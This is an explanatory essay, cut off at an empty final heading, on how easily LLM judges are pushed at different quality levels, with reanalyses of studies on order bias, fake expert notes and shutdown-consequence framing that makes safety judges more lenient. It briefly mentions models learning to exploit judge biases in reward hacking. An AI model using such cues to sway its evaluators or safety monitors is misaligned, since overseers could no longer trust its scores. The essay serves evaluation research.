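# Where on the quality scale LLM judges are easiest to push

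## What an LLM judge does and how it can be pushed

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, classifies or compares pieces of work, such as chatbot answers, computer programs, records of tasks that AI agents carried out, school essays or scientific papers. The model reads the work along with written instructions about what to look for, then returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of reasons. Some judges, called agentic judges, also have tools, so they can run the code or query the database they are assessing.

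Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". They wanted a cheaper substitute for human ratings of chatbots. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That average doesn't show whether the verdicts that could easily have gone the other way concern good work, bad work or work near the pass mark.

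### Where people use judges

LLM judges now do a lot of routine grading. FrontierScience, a benchmark of expert-written science questions, uses GPT-5 to grade answers because expert grading of every response would not scale, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Judges also supply training signals. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding answers that a judge scores highly against a written list of criteria. The judge's biases become part of the reward, and the model can learn to exploit them, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

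Safety testing also uses LLM judges. Anthropic has tested each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5 with a tool called Petri, which runs the model through simulated situations. A judge model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

Outside the AI industry, Singapore's education ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers mark geography essays, and English, history and social studies are next (Tushara, 2026, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*). The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had an AI system write one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review.

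### Three formats, and the cut-off between them

An LLM judge can give a score on a scale, such as 1 to 6 for an essay. It can also give one of two verdicts, such as pass or fail, correct or incorrect, or safe or unsafe. Or it can choose the better of two answers to the same question, sometimes with ties allowed. In each format, the instructions may include a reference solution to compare against.

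Forced choices and separate scores can disagree about the same work. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI judges evaluated 29 tasks, each 50 times by choosing between two answers and 50 times by scoring the answers separately. The judges often picked a winner even when their own average scores showed little difference. A forced choice therefore hides the quality gap, the difference in baseline quality between the two answers. Baseline quality is how good the work is by some independent standard, such as human ratings or a checked answer.

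The formats can also be nested. *LifeSearch* (2026) is a benchmark for AI research assistants in which the judge marks each item on a weighted checklist as pass or fail. The score is the weight of the passed items divided by the total weight. If the items have weights 3, 2 and 1, a report that passes those weighted 3 and 1 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Changing the verdict on the remaining item to a pass raises the score to 1.

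Turning a score into a yes-or-no decision requires a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. Each research question in FrontierScience is worth 10 rubric points, and OpenAI counts an answer as correct if it earns at least 7. The sample rubric allows half points, so an answer at 6.5 would go from incorrect to correct if the grader awarded a full point instead of half a point on one item. If a generous run raised another answer from 2 to 5, the benchmark result wouldn't change, because both scores are below 7.

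Anthropic has the same number in Bloom, a companion tool to Petri: a transcript that scores at least 7 out of 10 for some behaviour counts as showing that behaviour. (A high score is the bad outcome there, so the generous mistake is to score too low.)

### What counts as a push

A push is any change to the wording, context or presentation of a judgment that has no bearing on the quality of the work. The simplest push is to swap the order of two answers. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 answers from two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 rated the GPT-3.5 answer more detailed and superior when it came first, but picked Vicuna's when the researchers swapped them. To correct for this, they asked GPT-4 to judge the pair twice, once in each order, and called it a tie if the results disagreed.

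How much order matters depends on the judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the win rate of one position differed from 0.5. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position by roughly 69 to 31.

Describing the consequences of a judge's scores can also push those scores. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, added one sentence to the judge's instructions, for instance that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model under evaluation. This mostly made the judges more lenient, although the text to judge was identical and such consequences should not affect a safety judgment.

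A claimed expert opinion can also push a judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave agentic judges a false note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and was confident that it left requirements unmet (or, in the reverse version, that it met them all). The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested a milder cue on older judges. They attached labels such as "expert" to one of two unchanged answers, then swapped the labels, and the judges' choice shifted towards the expert label.

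Deferring to an expert is somewhat reasonable for a judge that can only read. It is much less reasonable for the judges in Brown and colleagues' paper, which could check for themselves. In one case, the judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and failed the run anyway.

Pushes are clearest when they leave the work itself unchanged, because a change to the work can change the score it deserves. Zheng and colleagues also padded answers by putting a reworded copy of a list in front of the original list. This padding adds no information but arguably makes an answer worse, so a judge that lowers its score in response may be scoring correctly.

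Verdicts can also change without a push, because a language model does not always return the same output twice. Experimenters therefore need an unpushed baseline. Brown and colleagues judged every item three times without the note and took the majority verdict. A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be pushed. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent from run to run but had some of the strongest order effects in the group.

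### How far a score moves and how often a decision changes

A score shift is the change in a score that a push causes, in points on the judge's scale. A flip is a change of verdict, such as from fail to pass. The size of a shift doesn't determine whether the verdict flips. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the pass mark is 3, a push that lifts an essay from 1 to 2 shifts its score by a quarter of the scale, but the essay still fails. A push that lifts an essay from 2.9 to 3.0 shifts its score by only 0.1 points, but the essay now passes.

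Fractional scores like 2.9 are plausible. If a judge scores an essay ten times and returns nine 3s and one 2, the average is 2.9, and a push that turns the 2 into a 3 raises the average to 3. An essay like this is a borderline item, meaning its verdict could easily have gone either way without a push.

Some flips correct a wrong verdict, but a harmful flip changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. Brown and colleagues calculate the harmful flip rate as a share of the items that the judge got right without the note. If a judge gets 80 of 100 items right without the note, and the note overturns 20 of those verdicts, the harmful flip rate is 25%.

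Researchers sometimes draw the line between a shift and a flip in different places, so a flip rate means little unless the reader knows the cut-off. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, 2026) counts any change in a two-way verdict, but on a 1–5 scale it counts only moves of two points or more. This sensibly filters out small jitter, but the changes it counts may not be the ones that matter to a user. For a school with a pass mark of 4, a drop from 4 to 3 turns a pass into a fail but isn't counted, while a rise from 1 to 3 is counted even though the result is still a fail.

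### Errors that need no push

LLM judges can make consistent errors without anyone pushing them, and these errors get confused with pushability. Leniency means judging work more favourably than the reference standard warrants, and severity means judging it less favourably. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports an everyday case of leniency. Judges are not always lenient, though. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 models with downloadable weights scored 1,000 school essays, and 12 of them gave lower scores on average than the human raters.

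*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) uses "leniency" more narrowly, to mean the share of a judge's errors that wrongly accept an answer. Two judges that each make 20 errors in 600 verdicts are equally accurate, but if 18 of one judge's errors are wrong passes and only 2 of the other's are, their leniency is 90% and 10%. Swapping one for the other would therefore change how many wrong answers pass, even though accuracy stays the same.

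Score compression occurs when a judge uses less of the scale than the reference standard does, so that weak work scores too high and strong work too low. Suppose human raters give three essays 1, 3 and 5 out of 6. A judge that is one point too lenient gives 2, 4 and 6, and subtracting a point corrects the scores. A judge that compresses scores gives 2, 3 and 4. Its average is correct, but the lowest score is too high and the highest too low, so adding or subtracting a constant can't correct both. Rangel and Davalos found compression in every model they tested.

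Score calibration, one of two senses of calibration, is agreement between a judge's scores and the reference standard at each level of the scale. Essays that the judge scores 2 should be essays that humans score 2, and likewise for 5. Rangel and Davalos improved it by combining the average of three models' scores with the essay's length, then using 100 human-scored essays to learn the combined value at which each score level should begin. In their worked example, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3. Its combined value was 3.68, between the boundaries for a 4 (3.43) and a 5 (4.08), so the essay got a 4. The human score was 5, so the correction removed one point of a two-point error.

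Score calibration matters most around the cut-off, where it can be poor even if overall agreement is good. Anthropic compared Bloom's judge with human labels on 40 transcripts and found particularly strong agreement at the extremes of the scale, which it considers the most important region because thresholds decide whether a behaviour is present. That agreement is reassuring for clear cases, but it doesn't show that the judge is accurate near the threshold. With a cut-off at 7, scoring a transcript that deserves a 6 just one point too high changes the result.

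Confidence calibration is how closely a judge's stated or apparent confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge reports 90% confidence on 100 verdicts, about 90 should be correct; if only 70 are, the judge is overconfident. *Jagged Judges*, a paper from Meta, cites earlier work in warning that language models tend to report too much confidence. A judge could do badly on one kind of calibration and well on the other. For example, it could compress essay scores but report low confidence on exactly the scores that are wrong.

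### Four rival answers

Intuitively, LLM judges should be easiest to push on borderline items, because the case for either verdict is nearly balanced and a small push can change the outcome. Gupta and colleagues prepared four kinds of response, one of them deliberately ambiguous, and describe the ambiguous kind as the most sensitive to context. Vaugrante and Hagendorff similarly found that changing how detailed the judge's instructions were switched the verdict on 2.5% of all items but on 17.5% of the ambiguous ones. This comparison is partly circular, because they counted an item as ambiguous when fewer than 90% of their 60 judge set-ups agreed on it.

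A second candidate is weak work, because it has the most headroom, the distance a score can still move before it reaches the end of the scale. For someone who wants a higher mark, an essay scored 1 out of 5 can gain four points, while one scored 5 can gain none. Compression can make this answer look better supported than it is. A judge that scores weak essays too high without any push has a standing error, but only a separate experiment can show whether those scores also move easily.

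The evidence that judges are easiest to push on strong work comes from Brown and colleagues. On four of their five datasets, a false note that the work had failed flipped more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded, so the judges more readily rejected good work than they approved bad work. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs. The result is suggestive, but "good" here means only that the work actually passed. It covers both flawless runs and runs that barely passed, and the latter could account for most of the flips.

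Or pushes may act equally everywhere. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

If a push adds the same amount to the bias term at every level of true quality, every score shifts by the same number of points unless it reaches the end of the scale. Flips would still be concentrated near the cut-off, because the shift can only carry nearby scores across it. Researchers who average score shifts and researchers who count flips could therefore give different but correct answers about where the same judge is easiest to push.

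## Why flips gather near a cut-off even if the push is equal everywhere

If a judge were equally easy to push at every level of quality, its pass rates would still change most near the cut-off. A short calculation shows by how much. To show that borderline items are especially easy to push, a study has to find a larger change than that.

### The pass/fail curve

Take a judge that passes or fails essays. Let q be an essay's quality, t the cut-off and s the noise in the judge's verdicts, all in points on the same scale. The logistic curve is a common model for the probability p that the essay passes:

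p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − t)/s))

An essay exactly at the cut-off passes half the time. If the cut-off is 3 and s is 0.5, an essay worth 4 passes 88% of the time and an essay worth 2 passes 12% of the time. Less noise makes the curve steeper, so with s at 0.1, an essay worth 3.5 passes 99% of the time.

Rearranging the equation gives the log-odds of a pass:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (q − t)/s

So the log-odds rise in a straight line with quality. An equal push adds the same constant, d, to the log-odds of every essay, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off. If s is 0.5 and d is −0.3, the judge behaves as if the cut-off had risen by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points, from 3 to 3.15.

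The effect on p depends on how steep the curve is where the essay sits. Write x for the log-odds, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The slope of p is exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x))². That is the product of 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is p, and exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x)), which is 1 − p. For a small push, then:

change in p ≈ d × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At 5% or 95% it is only 0.0475, about a fifth as much. With d = −0.3, the exact figures are:

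| Pass rate without the push | Pass rate with the push | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 35% | 28.5% | −6.5 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 42.6% | −7.4 | −0.3 |
| 95% | 93.4% | −1.6 | −0.3 |

In percentage points, borderline essays look six times as easy to push as hopeless ones, although the push is the same in every row. This problem could affect the ambiguous responses in Gupta and colleagues' safety experiment, because in one of the benchmarks judges already called 33–39% of them unsafe before any push.

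The approximation fails for strong pushes, which most change the pass rates of items that start on one side of the cut-off and end up equally far on the other. If d is −3, an essay with an 82% pass rate falls to 18%, a loss of 64 points, while an essay that starts at 50% falls to 5%, a loss of 45. A strong push towards failure can therefore make the judge look especially weak on good work, as a strong push towards passing can on bad work.

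Counting individual flips can also mislead because verdicts vary randomly between runs. If an essay has a 50% pass rate, two unpushed runs disagree about it half the time. If d is −0.3, an unpushed run and a pushed run also disagree half the time, even though the push has lowered the pass rate by 7.4 points. Repeated runs avoid this problem because they let researchers compare pass rates instead of single verdicts.

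### Do pushes really move the cut-off?

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates two reasons why a judge's error rate might change. The judge may have become worse at telling good work from bad (its sensitivity has fallen), or it may now reject work on stronger or weaker evidence than before (its criterion has moved). The criterion corresponds to t in the logistic model, while a fall in sensitivity would flatten the curve.

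In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens when a judge sees an account of how carefully another AI has worked. Five judges checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and the judges could always see the review that exposed the error. The researchers kept the recommendation and review text the same and varied the account, from none to a detailed walkthrough claiming that the AI had verified everything. They also varied whether a label showed which restaurant each review described.

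The detailed account made the judges stricter. When the reviews had no such labels, the judges wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations without an account and 60% with a detailed one, while the share of flawed recommendations they missed fell from 1.4% to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges' threshold for rejecting a recommendation (their criterion) shifted, while their ability to tell correct from flawed ones (their sensitivity) held steady.

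In percentage points, the account seems to have affected judgments of correct work far more than judgments of flawed work. But the rise from 39% to 60% is a change of 0.85 in log-odds, and the same change would raise the rejection rate for flawed work only from 98.6% to 99.4%. With 285 judgments in each condition, that means about two missed errors instead of four, and the judges actually missed none. These results fit an equal push well, but they would also fit a stronger push on the flawed work, because its rejection rate was already too close to 100% to rise much.

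Even if the push is equal at every level of quality, its size can differ between judges. In the same condition, the most elaborate account raised wrongful rejections from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, a push of 2.9 in log-odds, and from 22% to 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a push of 0.4.

Language models also show a separation between criterion and sensitivity in other decisions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same analysis to models deciding whether to refuse a request. Changing the standing instructions affected the models' general readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a given tool would improve a situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They moved the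 criterion with no significant change in sensitivity by training four models to imitate versions of themselves whose internal activity had been altered. That intervention is much more invasive than rewording a prompt, but it shows that the two properties can change separately.

The closest test of whether the push is equal everywhere comes from human judges. People are more likely to call a statement true if they have seen it before, and this effect seems largest for statements that about half of people believe. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reanalysed two experiments to compare four versions of the effect: constant, stronger for plausible statements, stronger for implausible ones, and strongest in the middle. These correspond to the four rival answers about LLM judges.

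The constant version predicted the data best in both experiments. It did 56 times better than the middle-peaking version in the first experiment and more than 1,000 times better in the second. Compared with the version with a stronger effect on implausible statements, it did more than 10,000 times better in the first experiment and more than 100 times better in the second. A separate check on the second experiment was less decisive, with the constant version ahead of that version by only 1.4 standard errors.

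Aktepe and Heck also show that a weaker test, used in an earlier study, can easily miss the difference. That test checked only whether the effect, in percentage points, peaked at 50%. When they simulated 80 statements with a small push that was strongest in the middle, the test ruled out a peak at 50% in only about 12% of cases. A peak at 50% is therefore weak evidence for either an equal push or one that is strongest in the middle.

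### Two answers and a preferred slot

The same curve describes a judge that chooses between two answers, except that the quality gap replaces the distance from the cut-off. Let g be the quality of the first answer minus that of the second, in log-odds units, and let b be the judge's preference for the first slot:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b)))

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this form with a separate b for each judge and trace it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model of paired comparisons.

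Even when b is fixed, order matters most when the two answers are equally good. Suppose b is 1. If the answers are equally good, either of them wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, a difference of 46 percentage points. If one answer is better by 2 units, it wins 95% of the time in first place and 73% in second, a difference of 22 points. At a gap of 4 units, the difference is only 4 points.

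Adding a constant for each judge's slot preference improves predictions of what it will choose. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets and found that this constant reduced prediction error on held-out judgments by 14–23%, measured by a standard penalty for confident mistakes. Some slot preferences are so strong that quality hardly affects the choice. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was shown the same two answers in both orders, it chose the first slot in more than 99% of judgments.

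*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimates a much smaller constant of −0.165 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. This favours the second slot, so the first of two equally good answers would win about 46% of the time. The printed confidence interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint because the estimate lies midway between −0.253 and −0.076.

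### The ends of the scale

A scale from 1 to 5 has four thresholds. An essay must cross the first to earn at least a 2, the second to earn at least a 3, and so on. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives each threshold its own logistic curve, using a model from educational testing. The average score is then 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of crossing each threshold.

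As an example, put the thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, set s to 0.5, and apply a push of one log-odds unit in either direction:

| Quality of the essay | Average score without a push | Shift from a generous push | Shift from a harsh push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | +0.32 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 3.00 | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 4.68 | +0.18 | −0.32 |

The middle essay moves by about half a point either way. The others move less because one or more thresholds are far above or far below their quality. The generous push raises the weak essay more than the strong one, and the harsh push lowers the strong essay more than the weak one, because an essay near one end of the scale has limited headroom in that direction. Someone who tested only generous pushes could mistake this headroom effect for a special weakness at the bottom of the scale. Testing both directions helps, because the effect moves to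 the other end of the scale when the push is reversed.

(The scale also compresses scores slightly without any push. Noise can raise the score of an essay worth 1 but can't lower it, so the average is 1.32.)

### How many items lie near the cut-off

The curve gives the risk for each item, but the total number of changed decisions also depends on how many items are at each level. Suppose two batches of 1,000 essays both get the −0.3 push from the first example.

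In one batch, 600 essays have a 50% chance of passing, 200 have a 5% chance and 200 have a 95% chance. The push removes about 45 passes from the 50% group and about 6 from the other two groups combined, so total passes fall from 500 to about 450.

In the other batch, only 100 essays have a 50% chance of passing, with 450 at 5% and 450 at 95%. This batch also starts with 500 expected passes, but the push removes only about 20. Each borderline essay is still more likely to flip than a clear one, but around 13 of the lost passes come from the clear cases because there are 900 of them.

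A judge could therefore look two and a half times as pushable on one benchmark as on another, even if the judge itself were the same. Schools have had a related problem. In Harvard Graduate School of Education's *growth and consequences*, the psychometrician Andrew Ho criticises the US No Child Left Behind Act for counting only whether students were proficient. A student's progress counted only if it took the student past the proficiency cut-off, which he says spread the incentives unevenly.

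### Is log-odds the right scale?

Comparing pushes requires choosing a scale, because a push that looks equal on one scale will usually look unequal on another. The medical guide *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other in differences, in ratios, or in both.

Log-odds are a sensible starting point because a constant effect is possible at any baseline. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) makes this case for medical treatments. By contrast, subtracting 7.4 percentage points from a 5% pass rate would give a negative probability. If borderline items really are easier to push, the concentration near the cut-off should remain after the change to log-odds. If it disappears, it came only from the shape of the curve.

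Any remaining pattern could still come from the choice of curve. Aktepe and Heck used the probit curve, which is based on the normal distribution and looks almost the same as the logistic. But a push that is equal everywhere on the probit scale is unequal in log-odds. A probit push of −0.2 equals −0.32 in log-odds at a 50% pass rate and −0.45 at 5%, so a modest excess at the extremes may not mean that judges are easier to push there.

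Real judges may not follow a smooth curve. Dong and colleagues found that a step function predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did. The models they tested responded to whether a tool would help, but hardly to how much it would help. If LLM judges behave this way, an item just above the cut-off may be no more uncertain than one far above it, so distance from the cut-off may be a poor guide to which items are borderline.

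The noise may also vary with quality. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) sets out a version of signal detection theory that allows for this. If a push raises the cut-off by 0.15 points for every essay, it lowers the log-odds by 0.3 where s is 0.5 and by 0.6 where s is 0.25. The push is then equal in points but not in log-odds, and either is a reasonable way to measure it.

Averaging can also make a push look smaller than it is. Suppose half the essays in a group have a 10% chance of passing and half have a 90% chance. The group's pass rate is 50%, although none of the essays is borderline. A push of −1 on every essay lowers the group's rate to 40%, which looks like a push of only −0.39. If every essay had started at 50%, the rate would have fallen to 27%.

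Averaging a judge's choices over both answer orders has a similar effect. It removes the bias towards one position but makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, the averaged choices respond to small quality gaps only 36% as strongly as the judge does in a fixed order.

Log-odds are also unstable when a verdict is rare. In one condition of Chen and colleagues' experiment, Google's gemma-3-27b wrongly rejected about three of 57 correct recommendations (5%). One fewer rejection would have changed the baseline log-odds by 0.4, more than the push in the first example. With no rejections, the log-odds are undefined unless a statistical correction is applied.

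People who use judges are affected by the judges' decisions, not by log-odds. Chen and colleagues calculate that among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed account prevents 7 missed errors and adds 105 wrongful rejections. It is worth having only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. Percentage points are the right scale for that calculation, whatever caused the change.

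Psychologists have argued about this problem since Loftus (1978) pointed out in *On interpretation of interactions* that researchers can infer an underlying process from response probabilities only if they specify how the two are related. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls a difference between groups "removable" if some change of scale makes the effects additive. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) warn in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that such differences don't allow firm conclusions about the underlying process.

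A push that raised the pass rate of weak essays and lowered that of strong ones would be unequal however the scale was stretched. Comparing essays that start with the same pass rate would also help reveal an unequal push. Suppose a judge passes a weak essay 35% of the time under a low cut-off and a strong essay 35% of the time under a high one. If the same push lowers one pass rate to 28% and the other to 15%, the shape of the curve can't explain the difference.

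Few experiments offer comparisons that clean, so the practical approach is to check the predictions on several scales at once:

| Where judges are easiest to push | Change in pass rate, in percentage points | Change in log-odds | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere alike | Largest near a 50% pass rate for small pushes; small near 0% and 100% | Same at every level of quality | Similar across the middle of the scale; smaller at the ends, especially the end the push moves towards |
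| Borderline work | Largest near 50%, with a sharper peak than an equal push gives | Largest near the cut-off | Largest near the cut-off, even if the cut-off isn't mid-scale |
| Weak work | Peak lies further below the cut-off than an equal push gives | Largest for weak work | Larger for weak work than headroom explains, in both directions |
| Strong work | Peak lies further above the cut-off than an equal push gives | Largest for strong work | Larger for strong work than headroom explains, in both directions |

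## Experiments that reword the instructions around fixed content

If researchers keep the work the same and change only the judge's instructions, any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the instructions. Gupta and colleagues did this with responses ranging from clearly safe to openly dangerous, so their results can show where in that range verdicts move most.

### Telling judges what their verdicts will cause

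Three judges labeled 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Of these, 600 came from HarmBench and 600 from WildGuard, which are both sets of harmful or adversarial requests, and 320 came from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. The responses from each set were split equally among four types.

For a request about household chemicals, a safe answer lists the hazards and says how to store the products. A refusal politely declines. A subtly harmful answer presents dangerous reactions as general knowledge and leaves out the warnings. An overtly harmful answer gives dangerous instructions. Judges should always pass the first two and flag the last. The subtly harmful answer is deliberately ambiguous, because a cautious judge should flag it but a lenient one could excuse it as informative.

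The judges were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each judged every response once with neutral instructions and once with each of three additions, for 18,240 judgments in total. Each addition briefly described the evaluation and then gave a consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

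Gupta and colleagues expected the first two to make judges more lenient and the third to make them stricter. On HarmBench, all three mostly made them more lenient:

| Judge | Type of response | Flagged as unsafe, neutral instructions | Change with retraining (points) | Change with shutdown (points) | Change with deployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Safe | 10.0% | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
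| | Refusal | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Subtly harmful | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| | Overtly harmful | 96.0% | −1.3 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Safe | 9.4% | −3.4 | −3.9 | −1.3 |
| | Refusal | 1.3% | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| | Subtly harmful | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| | Overtly harmful | 73.5% | −3.7 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Safe | 14.0% | −2.0 | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| | Refusal | 0.7% | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
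| | Subtly harmful | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| | Overtly harmful | 86.7% | −4.7 | +2.7 | −5.3 |

The largest shift came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers under neutral instructions and 23.3% when the instructions mentioned deployment. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ambiguous responses are the most susceptible, because judges are least confident about them and context can most easily change the verdict. The table seems to support this, since the subtly harmful answers shifted most in seven of the nine combinations of judge and addition and tied for the largest shift in another.

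### The same shifts in log-odds

For all three judges, though, the subtly harmful answers also started closest to a 50% flag rate, where the same shift in log-odds changes the percentage most. Gupta and colleagues report changes only in percentage points, so the log-odds figures below come from a reanalysis of their published rates. They leave out refusals, whose flag rates were too close to zero.

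| Judge | Type of response | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Safe | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| | Subtly harmful | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| | Overtly harmful | −0.30 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Safe | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| | Subtly harmful | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.49 |
| | Overtly harmful | −0.18 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Safe | −0.18 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
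| | Subtly harmful | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| | Overtly harmful | −0.36 | +0.25 | −0.40 |

For Qwen2.5-72B with the retraining addition, the three shifts are nearly equal, although in percentage points the subtly harmful answers move more than twice as far as either of the others. The subtly harmful answers fall the most in only two of the nine combinations.

The average shifts were even closer in log-odds, at −0.26 for safe answers and −0.27 for both subtly and overtly harmful ones. In percentage points, the average shift was −2.0 for safe answers, −5.9 for subtly harmful ones and −2.2 for overtly harmful ones. So on HarmBench, the extra susceptibility of ambiguous answers comes almost entirely from the shape of the logistic curve.

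That doesn't prove that the push is equal for each judge. Qwen2.5-72B moved most on the overtly harmful answers and DeepSeek-R1 moved least on them, and these differences cancel out. They may also be noise, since Qwen2.5-72B's shift of −0.74 means only that it passed 12 of 150 overtly harmful answers instead of 6.

DeepSeek-R1 with the deployment addition is the best case for Gupta and colleagues' reading. The shift is −0.49 for subtly harmful answers, against −0.16 for safe ones and +0.03 for overtly harmful ones, so the concentration survives the change of scale. But this is also the largest shift they picked out from many, and the gap between −0.49 and +0.03 is only about 1.4 standard errors. (That calculation treats the verdicts before and after the addition as separate samples, which probably overstates the uncertainty a little.)

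In their model of judge panels, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*) assume, but don't test, that a change of rubric adds the same constant to the log-odds of a judge's verdict on every item. The constant can differ between judges, which seems wise given the results above.

### Where the leniency fades or reverses

Gupta and colleagues produced WildGuard's subtly harmful answers with the same model as HarmBench's, and the judges flagged both sets about as often. If ambiguity made judges easy to push, their verdicts should have shifted on WildGuard too. With the deployment addition, which had caused its largest drop in flagging on HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 37.2% of the WildGuard answers, up from 34.9%. Qwen2.5-72B didn't become more lenient on them under any of the additions.

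Across all types of response, the average shift was −2.7 points on HarmBench but only −0.5 on WildGuard. Of the 36 combinations on each benchmark, 30 fell and 3 rose on HarmBench, 16 fell and 13 rose on WildGuard, and the rest didn't change. The paper's summary gives average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for the two benchmarks together, depending on the judge and addition, but its detailed results give an overall average of −1.6.

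The main significance test has similar problems. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 combinations as lenient, including those with no change. One judge flagged no HarmBench refusals to begin with, so it could not become more lenient on them. Their detailed results contain 46 falls, 10 unchanged rates and 16 rises, so the falls and unchanged rates add up to 56, not 58.

Falls still clearly outnumber rises, but the test also treats the 72 combinations as independent, which they aren't, because all three additions are compared with the same neutral verdicts. If a judge happened to be strict on the neutral run, all three additions would appear to make it lenient. The judges read each response only once under each set of instructions, so the experiment can't show how much their verdicts vary when the instructions stay the same.

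On MT-Bench, the additions changed the flag rates for different types of response in opposite directions. The questions are mostly harmless, so the "subtly harmful" answers are really answers with errors or omissions. With the retraining addition, DeepSeek-V3 flagged fewer of these (66.3%, down from 73.8%) but more of the refusals (63.8%, up from 55.0%). Both changes are 0.36 in log-odds. Every judge flagged more of the refusals under every addition, although DeepSeek-R1's results cover only about ten refusals.

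This is better evidence of an unequal push than anything on HarmBench, because no change of scale can turn a rise into a fall. But it doesn't show that borderline items are easier to push, since both groups started fairly near the middle. The effect depended on the type of response. A refusal to answer a harmless question is unhelpful rather than unsafe, so the judges may have been using "unsafe" to mean "bad", and the additions may have made them penalise unhelpfulness more.

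Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. The search terms included "production" and "consequence". Such common words should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean the search didn't work.

All three judges have downloadable weights, and none was a leading model when the paper appeared in April 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence about the strongest current judges.

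### Rewording a safety policy

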